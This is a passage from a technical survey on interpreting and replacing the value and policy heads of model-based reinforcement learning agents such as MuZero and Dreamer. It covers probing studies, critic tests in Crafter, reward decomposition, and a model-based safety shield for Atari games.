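| Cao and colleagues: reward from policy and values | an optimal policy whose probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another | probabilities mostly show only which action is best |
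| Yau and colleagues: outcomes from belief maps | a map recorded during training | no map |
| Letcher and colleagues: dynamics from Q-values | Q-values, usually for several rewards, and a fully visible state | one reward, and often a partly hidden state |
| Richens and colleagues: dynamics from a policy | goals as an input, and competence at long sequences of them | no goal input |

The first row can produce badly wrong rewards. With two actions, the 1% uniform part of DreamerV3's policy keeps the probability of a left turn at 0.5% or more, and its entropy weight is 0.0003. At $\gamma = 0.997$, an accurate critic gives the junction a value of about 4.95. The formula by Cao and colleagues would then value the coin at $4.95 + 0.0003 \times \log 0.005 \approx 4.95$ points, though it is worth 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)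 excludes such policies because a policy that nearly always takes the best action, apart from a fixed share of random choices, doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. MuZero's play at low temperature has the same problem.

P-learning is also difficult to apply to MuZero because the value head scores states, not actions, so the search has to compute Q-values with the explicit dynamics model. Inverting those Q-values would tend to return that same model, not any different dynamics the value head reflects. Dreamer's critic also scores only states. TD-MPC2's value head does score actions, but Q-values for one reward would usually still be too few to recover the dynamics of a random world. Letcher and colleagues prove that for some environments with four or more states, one reward isn't enough even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

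The method of Richens and colleagues gives an agent a choice between two goals, which isn't possible if the agent can't receive a goal. Someone could change MuZero's reward predictor to express a new goal, but its value head would still estimate returns for the old reward, so the agent wouldn't have the competence that their theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Chess doesn't meet this assumption, because nobody can put a captured piece back, unless starting a new game counts as a move.

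Dreamer 4 is closer to what they describe, since it accepts instructions such as mining a log. However, each instruction names only one item, and the agent rarely obtains a diamond. Training an agent on many combined goals might make its dynamics recoverable, but it would also change the heads, so the result would describe the new agent rather than the one whose decision needed explaining.

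## Examining the value head and the policy network directly

Anyone who has a trained agent can read and change any number inside its heads. Researchers can therefore look inside the network for the quantities its outputs depend on, rather than infer what a head contains from its outputs alone.

### Reading a concept from a network's activations

The usual tool is a probe, like the classifier that Kwon and colleagues trained to detect obstacles. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot z + b$ of a network's activations $z$. To build one for grey walls at the junction, a researcher records the robot's activations on a thousand visits, labels each visit by wall colour, fits the weights on most of the visits and tests them on the rest. High accuracy on the test visits means that the activations contain the wall colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

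A concept that a probe can read may still have no effect on the output. Suppose the robot's state consists of two numbers: $d$, the number of unrewarded steps left before the rewarded one, and $g$, which is 1 if the walls are grey. The value head computes $v = 5\gamma^{d}$, which gives 4.05 at the junction and 4.5 on the first corridor square. A probe for grey walls would always be right, even though changing $g$ would never change $v$.

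A probe can also pick up the wrong concept. If all the corridors with a prize, and no others, had grey walls in the recorded visits, a probe for "prize nearby" could score perfectly by detecting only grey walls ($g$).

Noise in the dynamics lowered the reward of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's CartPole planner, but probes still recovered the physical state perfectly. When they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function, linear probes did badly, but nonlinear probes recovered all the information. Accurate probes therefore don't show that an agent predicts well, and information that a linear probe misses may still be present.

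They also probed the states of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. In most conditions, the probes' error for positions was 0–7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled data. For velocities, it was 3–22%. These results show what information Dreamer's actor and critic receive, but not how the two networks use it.

To test whether a network uses a concept, a researcher can shift the activations $z$ along the probe's direction $w$, to $z + \alpha w$, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

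### Chess concepts and AlphaZero's value head

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for chess concepts on all 20 blocks of AlphaZero's network and at many points in its training. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones.

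McGrath and colleagues scored the probes for numerical concepts with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without any search. As a control, they trained probes on the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, which suggests that the network computes these concepts rather than just copying its input forward.

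Some concepts, including threats and differences in material, were easiest to read in early blocks and much harder in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or keep them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Since the value head takes only the last block's activations as input, finding a concept in an early block is weak evidence that it reaches the head.

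To connect the concepts to the value head itself, McGrath and colleagues predicted its output from them:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ is the list of concept values for a position. When $c$ held only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights and other pieces, the fitted weights approached the piece values that beginners learn. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material began to predict the value head's output after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps and later.

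Suppose, for illustration, that an extra knight has a weight of 0.3, so the formula gives a position with one a value of $\tanh(0.3) \approx 0.29$. If the value head outputs 0.31, material seems to explain nearly all of it. But people usually want an explanation for the positions where the formula fails. If the agent has sacrificed the knight and the value head still outputs 0.4, the formula gives −0.29 and doesn't explain the difference.

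McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation, and that testing causation by experiment would be difficult. Changing the activations directly may produce a combination that no real position would, and this may make the output meaningless. Changing the position alters several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attacker, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so the move changes more than the threat to the queen.

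### Concepts in Hex and whether the agent uses them

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combines probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. One useful pattern is the bridge, in which two of a player's stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other.

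For each of nine such concepts, they generated 2,500 boards and trained probes on the network's layers. A probe might succeed just by memorising patterns, so as a control they also trained it on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way. This shuffling preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They counted only the accuracy above this control.

For each concept, they then built 100 boards that the agent could win only by using it. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect stones. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. In 25% of the tests, it still played a move that made no difference.

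The probes were also less accurate for these cells, so the network may represent them poorly. But AlphaZero's reward depends only on who wins, and a wasted move in a decided game doesn't change the reward, so an agent that represented dead cells perfectly could still fill them. The test can't distinguish an agent that doesn't recognise a dead cell from one that does but values the move the same as any other.

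The full agent, with search, began to pass the tests of play before the probes improved and before the policy network could pass the tests without search. Lovering and colleagues infer that the agent first found the concepts through search, and that the policy prior came to reflect them as the policy network learned to match the search. They didn't test whether an error in the network's representation of a board causes an error in play on that board, so the link between the probes and the moves remains a correlation.

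### A critic tested by changing one thing at a time

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed the critic's input rather than its activations. Their agent learned to play Crafter through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a policy and a critic without a dynamics model. Crafter gives a reward of 1 for the first completion of each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or eating a plant. The agent also receives +0.1 for each point of health it regains and −0.1 for each point it loses. The discount factor is 0.99.

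The agent receives a list of the objects in view and in its inventory, not an image, so the researchers could edit one entry and leave the rest unchanged. They froze the agent after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

Each test used several versions of a recorded state, and the rules of the game determined in advance how the critic should rank them. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so one test varied the presence of the diamond and the pickaxe independently, giving four versions. The version with both was expected to have the highest value. A critic that had only associated diamonds with reward would rate a diamond highly even without the pickaxe.

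| Expected ordering | States tested | Ordering met | If values were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value, early and late in the game | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |
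| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| The same for a nearby cow, when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

The sampling error is under one percentage point in every row, but all the results come from one trained agent. For the diamond and iron tests, Naderi and colleagues left out states where the agent carried enough material to make a new pickaxe. This removed only 21 states from the diamond test but a third of the candidates from the iron test.

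Adding wood, stone and pickaxes to an otherwise unchanged early state generally lowered the critic's value estimate. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so an agent that has already collected a lot has less reward ahead of it. The agent has no memory, and its critic seems to use the inventory as a proxy for how far the game has progressed.

This shortcut can distort the value the critic assigns to individual objects. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but when stone is in view, the critic usually assigns a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe than if it doesn't. Stone is common, so the drop in value from an extra inventory item apparently outweighs the benefit of being able to mine stone.

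The diamond test supports a narrower claim than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. Every state came from the moment before the agent collected a diamond, when it was already facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory. A critic that had only learned that this combination comes just before a reward would pass, even if it represented nothing else about how the world changes. A better test would place the diamond ten tiles away, with an open path in one version and a wall of lava in the other. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only diamonds within immediate reach. They also replaced missing diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine, so the comparison wasn't entirely neutral.

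### Why the Crafter agent walks into lava

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent died by walking into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others.

The rules of Crafter are enough to predict that stepping onto a lava tile ends the episode, and running the policy as well is enough to predict that the agent will take that step, but neither prediction explains why it does. The agent might not distinguish lava from safe ground, might have no incentive to avoid lava, or might have a policy that favours lava over the alternatives.

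The reward rules suggest a reason. Entering lava ends the episode at no cost, whereas an agent that starves from full health loses nine points of health, for a total penalty of up to 0.9. Even an agent that survives loses a little whenever its health drops and recovers. Losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later gives

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$$

Once the agent has completed nearly all the achievements it can, little positive reward remains to offset such losses, and dying immediately can give a higher return than staying alive.

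The critic's outputs partly support this explanation. Just before the agent entered lava, the predicted value was negative in 71.84% of cases, so by the critic's estimate, continuing was worse than an immediate end. The explanation needs a further assumption to fit the other 28%. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, although the agent still had full health in 57.2%. These figures would be more informative if compared with those for similar late-game states in which the agent stayed out of the lava, because supplies are probably often low by then.

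Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with an extra 2-point penalty for any death. This agent no longer ended its episodes by entering lava, and it did significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements. Its avoidance of lava is consistent with the new penalty. Entering lava now loses the agent 2 points, but surviving another 100 steps and then starving loses it at most 0.9 for its health and $2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73$ for its death, or 1.63 in total.

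The second agent shows that the deaths depended on the reward rules, but not whether the first agent had been heading for the lava or had stopped avoiding it, since the penalty would correct both. A tester could find out by editing the first agent's states. If the agent turns away from the lava when the tester refills its food and water, its low supplies were part of the cause. If the tester moves the lava to the other side and the agent changes direction to reach it, the policy favours lava.

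Most of this explanation came from the reward rules, which anyone can read. The critic added evidence that the agent's estimated value of staying alive was often negative. An analyst with only a readable dynamics model would have neither the rules nor the critic, and could report that the agent died but not why.

These results may not carry over to Dreamer. The PPO agent is model-free, and its critic learned from real experience and takes only the current observation as input. Dreamer's critic learns mainly from imagined rollouts and takes the agent's memory as input, so it could keep track of past achievements without relying on the inventory, or it could have other shortcuts. Finding out would require running the same orderings on Dreamer's critic, which is possible because DreamerV3 can already play in worlds like Crafter. The tester would also have to edit the preceding images, as in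 tests of the actor.

### Look-ahead inside policy networks

The policy prior in Leela Chess Zero seems to contain some look-ahead of its own. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al.) did this on chess puzzles, replacing one square's activations with those from a different position and measuring how much this hurt the network's choice of move.

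Jenner and colleagues found that certain squares that become important only later in the winning line had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

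The interference makes this stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network's choice depends on what it stores about future moves. But the experiments used positions in which the network finds a single best line, so they show that it can look ahead, not how often it does so in ordinary positions, where several moves may be about equally good.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in an agent that plays Sokoban and has no explicit dynamics model. Probes on its activations could read out a plan, made up of the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When the researchers added vectors representing a different plan to the activations, the agent followed that plan, so the plan was affecting its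 actions. During training, the agent began to form plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving.

A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), traced the planning in a Sokoban network of this kind to individual weights. The network stores the future pushes of each box in particular channels of its memory. Some of the weights connecting these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a transition model. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it removes the last steps of a plan that runs into an obstacle.

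A policy network like this contains both a plan and some of the dynamics needed to make it. MuZero's prior could work the same way, given that it solves 85% of Sokoban puzzles without search. If it does, a readable dynamics model would not show the prior's plan or the dynamics it contains. The prior could also keep using its own version of the dynamics after someone corrected the explicit model. Nobody seems to have checked this.

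### Concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a way to look for new ones. Its analysis suggests that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. The researchers used the program's training history to select complex positions, and extracted candidate concepts from the network's activations without labels from human players. Each concept came with prototypes, which are positions that illustrate it.

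Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the prototypes and improved at solving such positions. This suggests that human experts can learn at least some of what AlphaZero's network contains, even where chess theory has no name for it.

The grandmasters' improvement is weaker evidence that they had understood the network. Only four grandmasters took part, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. A grandmaster could also have learned a different rule that gives the same move as AlphaZero in the positions studied. The researchers found only a subset of the possible concepts, and they point out that a single plan can involve several. To check whether a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept or a similar one, the researchers could compose positions in which the two would lead to different moves.

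### The heads of Dreamer and MuZero

Very little research examines the value or policy heads of MuZero or Dreamer, perhaps partly because few tools suit them. Poupart (2025) notes that popular interpretability software rarely fits reinforcement learning agents, which often consist of several connected networks with multiple inputs and outputs. Poupart's *TDHook* library is meant to fix this by letting researchers read and change the activations of any PyTorch model.

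In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) looked for the parts of the agent that store memories and act on them. They searched for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that can do the task when everything else is switched off. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full performance. By using these circuits to edit the model, the researchers could change the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

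In a DreamerV3 of the default size, 0.16% of the parameters would still be 320,000, so finding a circuit is only the start of an explanation. A circuit that can do the task alone isn't necessarily the one that the full agent uses. Sobotka and colleagues found that switching off everything outside the circuit can improve an agent that hasn't finished training, so selecting a circuit can itself add skill. The 90% success rate is good evidence that the circuits give control over behaviour, but an edit can work without anyone knowing why.

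In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) compared the actor with the rest of the agent. A small DreamerV3 learned four simple grid-world tasks one after another, keeping all its earlier experience for training. Afterwards, it still did well on three of the tasks, but on the other, crossing a room divided by walls, its average reward in the three training runs was only 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

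The reward predictor still distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after learning this task, although Nijjer had predicted in writing that it would forget the task. Only the actor's behaviour had collapsed, while the critic's average value for states from old tasks had risen from 0.84 to 0.91.

Nijjer interprets the high values as knowledge the critic has kept, but they may instead be out of date. A state's value depends on the current policy, so an accurate critic should lower its estimates when the actor gets worse. Estimates that stay high may reflect an earlier, better actor. The values can't be compared directly with the reward figures, because the states came from stored episodes and the rewards from new ones. Rolling out the current actor from the same states would settle the question.

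Nijjer then froze the world model, reward predictor and critic, and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts. Dreamer's usual update did not recover the lost skill in any of the three runs. When the actor instead learned to imitate the quarter of its own imagined rollouts that the frozen reward predictor and critic scored highest, it recovered the skill in all three, with rewards of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85. The frozen parts could therefore still distinguish good rollouts from bad ones while the actor was choosing poor actions.

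This matters for anyone who explains a Dreamer action by showing that the critic assigns its outcome a higher value than the alternatives. Before the repair, the critic and reward predictor would have scored one route across the room higher, but the actor would often have taken another, so explaining the actor's choices requires testing the actor itself.

In another experiment, Nijjer froze the actor after its first task and continued training the world model without the old experience. The agent's average reward on that task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. The actor's weights had not changed, but the states it received no longer meant the same thing. A probe trained on the earlier states would presumably have failed too, so researchers have to repeat their tests after every round of training to check that their explanations still hold.

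A simple rule for scoring imagined rollouts also included meaningless values. In a short task with lava, 99.7% of the rollouts ended before the 15-step limit, but the rule kept adding the critic's outputs for states imagined after the end. All of these results come from a single-author preprint with three runs per experiment in very small worlds, so they show what can happen in a Dreamer agent but don't establish what usually happens.

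No study seems to have found concepts in MuZero's value head or policy prior and then tested whether they affect its decisions. The AlphaZero results are the closest substitute, because the two agents' heads have similar functions and training. But AlphaZero's network always evaluates real board positions, whereas MuZero's heads mostly evaluate predicted hidden states, which drift away from those that real observations would produce. A concept that a probe can read at the root of the search tree might therefore be unreadable five steps down, so researchers would have to test the probes at every depth.

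### When a head counts as explained

An explanation of a head should predict the head's output in cases not used to develop the explanation, including cases with altered inputs or activations. New but unaltered cases aren't enough, because they can't separate features that always occur together, such as the grey walls and the prize.

A person must also be able to make the prediction without running the network. An exact copy of the value head would pass every test but explain nothing. Similarly, extracting a dynamics model from an agent's Q-values shows what the values imply, but not how the network computes them.

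One way to put a number on success is to compare the changes that the explanation predicts, $\Delta e$, with the changes in the head's output, $\Delta v$, over a set of edits:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta v - \Delta e)^2}{\sum (\Delta v)^2}$$

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts no change scores 0. Suppose somebody claims that the robot's value head computes 0.9 times the prize on the first corridor square, where its output is 4.5. A tester tries three edits and gets these made-up results:

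| Edit | Predicted change | Change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the prize from 5 points to 2 | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| Remove the prize | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Paint the grey walls blue | 0 | −1.0 |

The score is $1 - 3.29/16.25 \approx 0.80$. The explanation is mostly right about the prize but leaves out an effect of wall colour, and the table shows what to investigate next. If the tester had tried only the first edit, the score would have been above 0.99.

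The score depends heavily on which edits are chosen, so someone other than the explanation's author should choose them. Some should be cases in which the head is likely to be wrong. A good explanation of KataGo's value head, for example, would have let a tester predict that it overrates groups arranged in a ring. The tester can compare predicted and actual action probabilities for a policy network in the same way. For MuZero, the test should also cover the move the agent plays after search.

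No study of a value head or policy network described here reports a test this broad. Jenner, Bush and their colleagues changed activations and got the effects they expected, but only for one aspect of the policy in selected situations. Naderi and colleagues predicted how the critic would rank edited states, but not how large the differences would be. The critic's ranking also differed from the expected order in 153 of the 3,483 diamond states, and a full explanation would have to predict which ones.

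## Replacing or bounding the heads instead of interpreting them

Nobody has explained a value head or policy network well enough to pass such a test, so a developer with a readable dynamics model might prefer not to try explaining them. The developer could plan without the heads, train heads whose outputs are easier to read, or leave the existing heads uninterpreted and use the dynamics model to block dangerous actions.

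### Planning on the model alone

PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, had no value head or policy network. It simulated many action sequences in its learned model, added up the predicted rewards and took the first action of the best plan it found. If the dynamics are readable and a person writes the reward function, a log of such a search is enough to explain the choice of action completely. For example, the robot at the junction turns right because that plan's predicted reward is 4.05 and the other's is 1.

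But the planner can only count rewards within its horizon. If the robot plans two steps ahead, it finds 0 points on the right and 1 on the left, so it takes the coin. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an example of the same problem, in which a robot can see two squares ahead. It avoids a vat of acid beside it but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat.

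The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. With Atari's 18 actions, there are $18^{15} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of fifteen actions, and some tasks take far longer. Reaching a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 24,000 steps. A planner can sample sequences instead of trying them all, but it may miss the good ones. A learned model's errors also build up over long rollouts, and even with a nearly perfect model, LeWM's planner could not reliably swing up a pole without a value head.

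In short games, random play to the end can stand in for a value head. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten two-player games and five recorded plays of each, and had it write each game as a Python program. A tree search then ran 1,000 simulations per move on the program. In eight of the games, the search used no value function and scored each new leaf by averaging the final scores of ten random playouts. An observer can trace every value in such a search to final scores under readable rules, but the leaf scores describe what happens when both players move at random.

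In Connect Four, this agent won all 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, and only three wins were forfeits. Its perfect records in backgammon and a new variant of chess are much weaker evidence, because Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon games and 189 of the 200 chess games. The agent lost over 90% of its backgammon games against the same search running on the true rules. That result is hard to reconcile with Lehrach and colleagues' statement that the two were similarly good, or with a program that predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly.

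They also trained a policy and a critic inside the generated programs. In games where both players see everything, the search without heads beat the trained policy, except when the policy moved first in a larger version of tic-tac-toe. The policy had trained only against random opponents, so this result isn't evidence that heads are useless. AlphaZero's heads, trained against a steadily improving opponent, made its search far stronger than random continuations would have.

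Readable code can still be wrong. The program Gemini wrote for the card game gin rummy passed only 78% of its tests after 500 repair attempts, and the agent that planned with it forfeited 94% of its games against an agent that searched with the true rules.

### Splitting a value by type of reward

If planning needs a value head, a developer can at least make it output more than one number. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes reward decomposition, in which the designer sorts rewards into types that mean something to people, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game. The agent learns a separate value for each type $c$, and these add up to the usual value:

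$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) with using such charts to explain choices between actions.

Suppose the second step of the robot's corridor is slippery. The robot falls there 20% of the time, losing 10 points, and then carries on to the prize. With $\gamma = 0.9$, falls reduce the expected return by $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$ points.

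| Type of reward | Turn right | Turn left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 4.05 | 0 | +4.05 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Falls | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Total | 2.25 | 1 | +1.25 |

The last column shows that the robot goes right because the prize outweighs the coin and the expected falls combined. A single value of 2.25 wouldn't have shown that the robot was accepting a risk.

The numbers in the table are still network outputs. If the network gave 3.05 for the prize and −0.8 for falls, the total and the decision would stay the same, but the explanation would understate the danger by more than half. A tester with a readable dynamics model can catch this error by counting falls in rollouts, which is an advantage over having only a single value. But even a correct value of −1.8 for falls doesn't show whether the network responds to the slippery floor or to the colour of the walls.

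Every component also has to predict what happens under the policy that the whole agent follows. If each were instead trained as though the agent would take the action that scores best on that component alone, the falls component might describe a robot that turns back before the slippery square and the prize component a robot that crosses it. Their sum would then be the value of doing both, which no robot can do.

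The designer must choose the types before training, so a Dreamer agent that learned from a single reward signal would need a new critic. The survey also says people need further explanatory steps before they can act on such an explanation.

Splitting the value makes it easier to ask what would happen if the designer cared about something else. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives each component a weight:

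$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Changing a weight doesn't change what the component predicts, so the designer can see the effect of the change without retraining anything. If the designer doubles the penalty for falls, the right turn's value drops to $4.05 - 3.6 = 0.45$, and the left turn, at 1, becomes the better choice.

Successor features generalise the idea. The network predicts discounted totals of features, such as the number of falls or visits to a square, and a separate list of weights turns those totals into a value. The belief maps of Yau and colleagues resemble a version with one feature per state. But the totals describe the old policy. If the corridor had a dry detour that the old policy never took, the new weights would give the right value for crossing the slippery square but would not give the detour's value.

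### Splitting a value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split a value by when the rewards arrive. Their network outputs the next $N$ expected rewards separately, each already discounted, and one final number for everything later:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \ \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge N}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

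In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At $\gamma = 0.95$, up has a value of 3.26 and down has a value of 3.52, but these totals don't show why the values differ. Splitting them by time step gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down because the coins come sooner.

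Towers and colleagues tested the method on Atari by retraining deep Q-networks to give the longer output. In a run that predicted 25 separate rewards, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in Breakout (399 against 387), Space Invaders (1,444 against 1,324) and Ms. Pacman (2,756 against 2,433). Training was about 10% slower. In a position from the submarine game Seaquest, the predictions for firing and for doing nothing differed by one early spike and one later spike, then converged. Firing at once apparently brought the same reward a little sooner and made no difference after that.

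The final entry can combine most of the value into one number. With 40 separate rewards and the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, a constant reward would leave 67% of the value in that entry, or 89% at Dreamer's 0.997. Towers and colleagues can let each reward entry cover several steps, but at 0.997 each of the 40 would have to cover 39 steps to leave less than 1% of the value in the final entry.

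The separate entries are also learned estimates. The first entry is trained on the reward the agent receives, and the others are trained on the network's own predictions one step later, so most of the vector depends on bootstrapping. Training only the sum didn't produce the right vector, because many different vectors have the same sum. The tests didn't include a Dreamer or MuZero agent.

Developers can split a value by reward type and time step at once. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a method that predicts each type of reward at each future step. For the robot, this would give a fall penalty of 1.8 at the second step and a prize of 4.05 at the third, and a tester could compare each entry with a rollout.

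### Values written as code

A value function written as a program has no hidden weights. Lehrach and colleagues asked Gemini to write such functions for their games. In one game, Bargaining, two players divide a pool of items that each of them values differently. Before anyone has made an offer, the program for this game estimates that a player will get half of what the whole pool is worth to them. If the opponent has just made an offer, it returns what that offer is worth to the player or half of what the pool is worth to them, whichever is higher.

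Gemini wrote another Bargaining program when it had no access to the hidden information in the recorded games. This program takes the midpoint between the opponent's offer and what the player last asked for. Suppose the pool is worth 10 points to a player who last asked for 8, and the opponent's offer would leave them 4. The first program gives $\max(4, 5) = 5$ and this one gives $(4 + 8)/2 = 6$.

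Anyone can see where the 5 and the 6 come from, so people could fully explain the value function of an agent that used either program. But they can't tell from the code alone which estimate is better. Lehrach and colleagues could correct the dynamics programs by comparing them with recorded games, but they had no correct values to check the value functions against. They generated several candidates and chose among them with a tournament played inside the generated game. Value functions helped in only two of the ten games, Bargaining and the larger tic-tac-toe. Nobody has shown that a short, readable program can replace a strong learned value head in chess or Ms. Pacman without weakening play.

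Developers can also add outputs to answer people's questions. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained networks in small grid worlds to output a policy and also report which squares an agent could reach, how far away they were and which goal was better.

| Training | Overlap of predicted and true reachable squares | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Control only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
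| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The network in the first row gave almost perfect answers about where the agent could go but still chose poor actions. Correct answers from one output therefore don't show that the policy output uses the same knowledge. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and training on questions alone gave the policy little signal for choosing good actions.

### Blocking actions with a shield

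Goodall and Belardinelli built a shield for DreamerV3, a program that checks the agent's proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Someone first has to define the violations, which in Seaquest are being hit, running out of oxygen and surfacing without a rescued diver. Dreamer then learns to predict a cost for states that break these rules, and a second policy learns to minimise that cost while ignoring reward.

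At every step of the game, the shield works as follows:

1. The ordinary actor proposes an action.
2. The shield runs 512 rollouts of 15 steps in Dreamer's dynamics model. All of them begin with the proposed action and continue with the actor's own choices.
3. It adds up the predicted costs in each rollout. Two extra critics estimate the cost after the last imagined step, and the shield adds the lower estimate, which is meant to extend the check to 30 steps.
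4. It counts the rollouts whose cost is too low to include a violation within those 30 steps.
5. If at least 99% of the rollouts pass, which means 507 of the 512, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the second policy chooses.

The aim is at least a 90% chance of staying within the rules for 30 steps. The stricter 99% leaves a margin $\epsilon$ of 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many rollouts $m$ are enough to keep the error within that margin, except with probability $\delta$:

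$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \ \text{ (true dynamics)}, \qquad m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \ \text{ (learned model)}$$

With 512 rollouts, the first formula gives a confidence of 99.95% and the second only 75%. The learned model must also be accurate enough that, in every state, its probability for any set of next states differs from the true one by at most $0.09/30 = 0.003$. Dreamer's training tends to reduce this error, but Goodall and Belardinelli only hope that it becomes this small and have not shown that it does. A transparent dynamics model with correct rules would remove both problems and let the shield run all 30 steps without the extra critics.

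These are the results after 10 million steps in each game, with one training run per agent:

| Game | Violations without shield | With shield | Change | Best score without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
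| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

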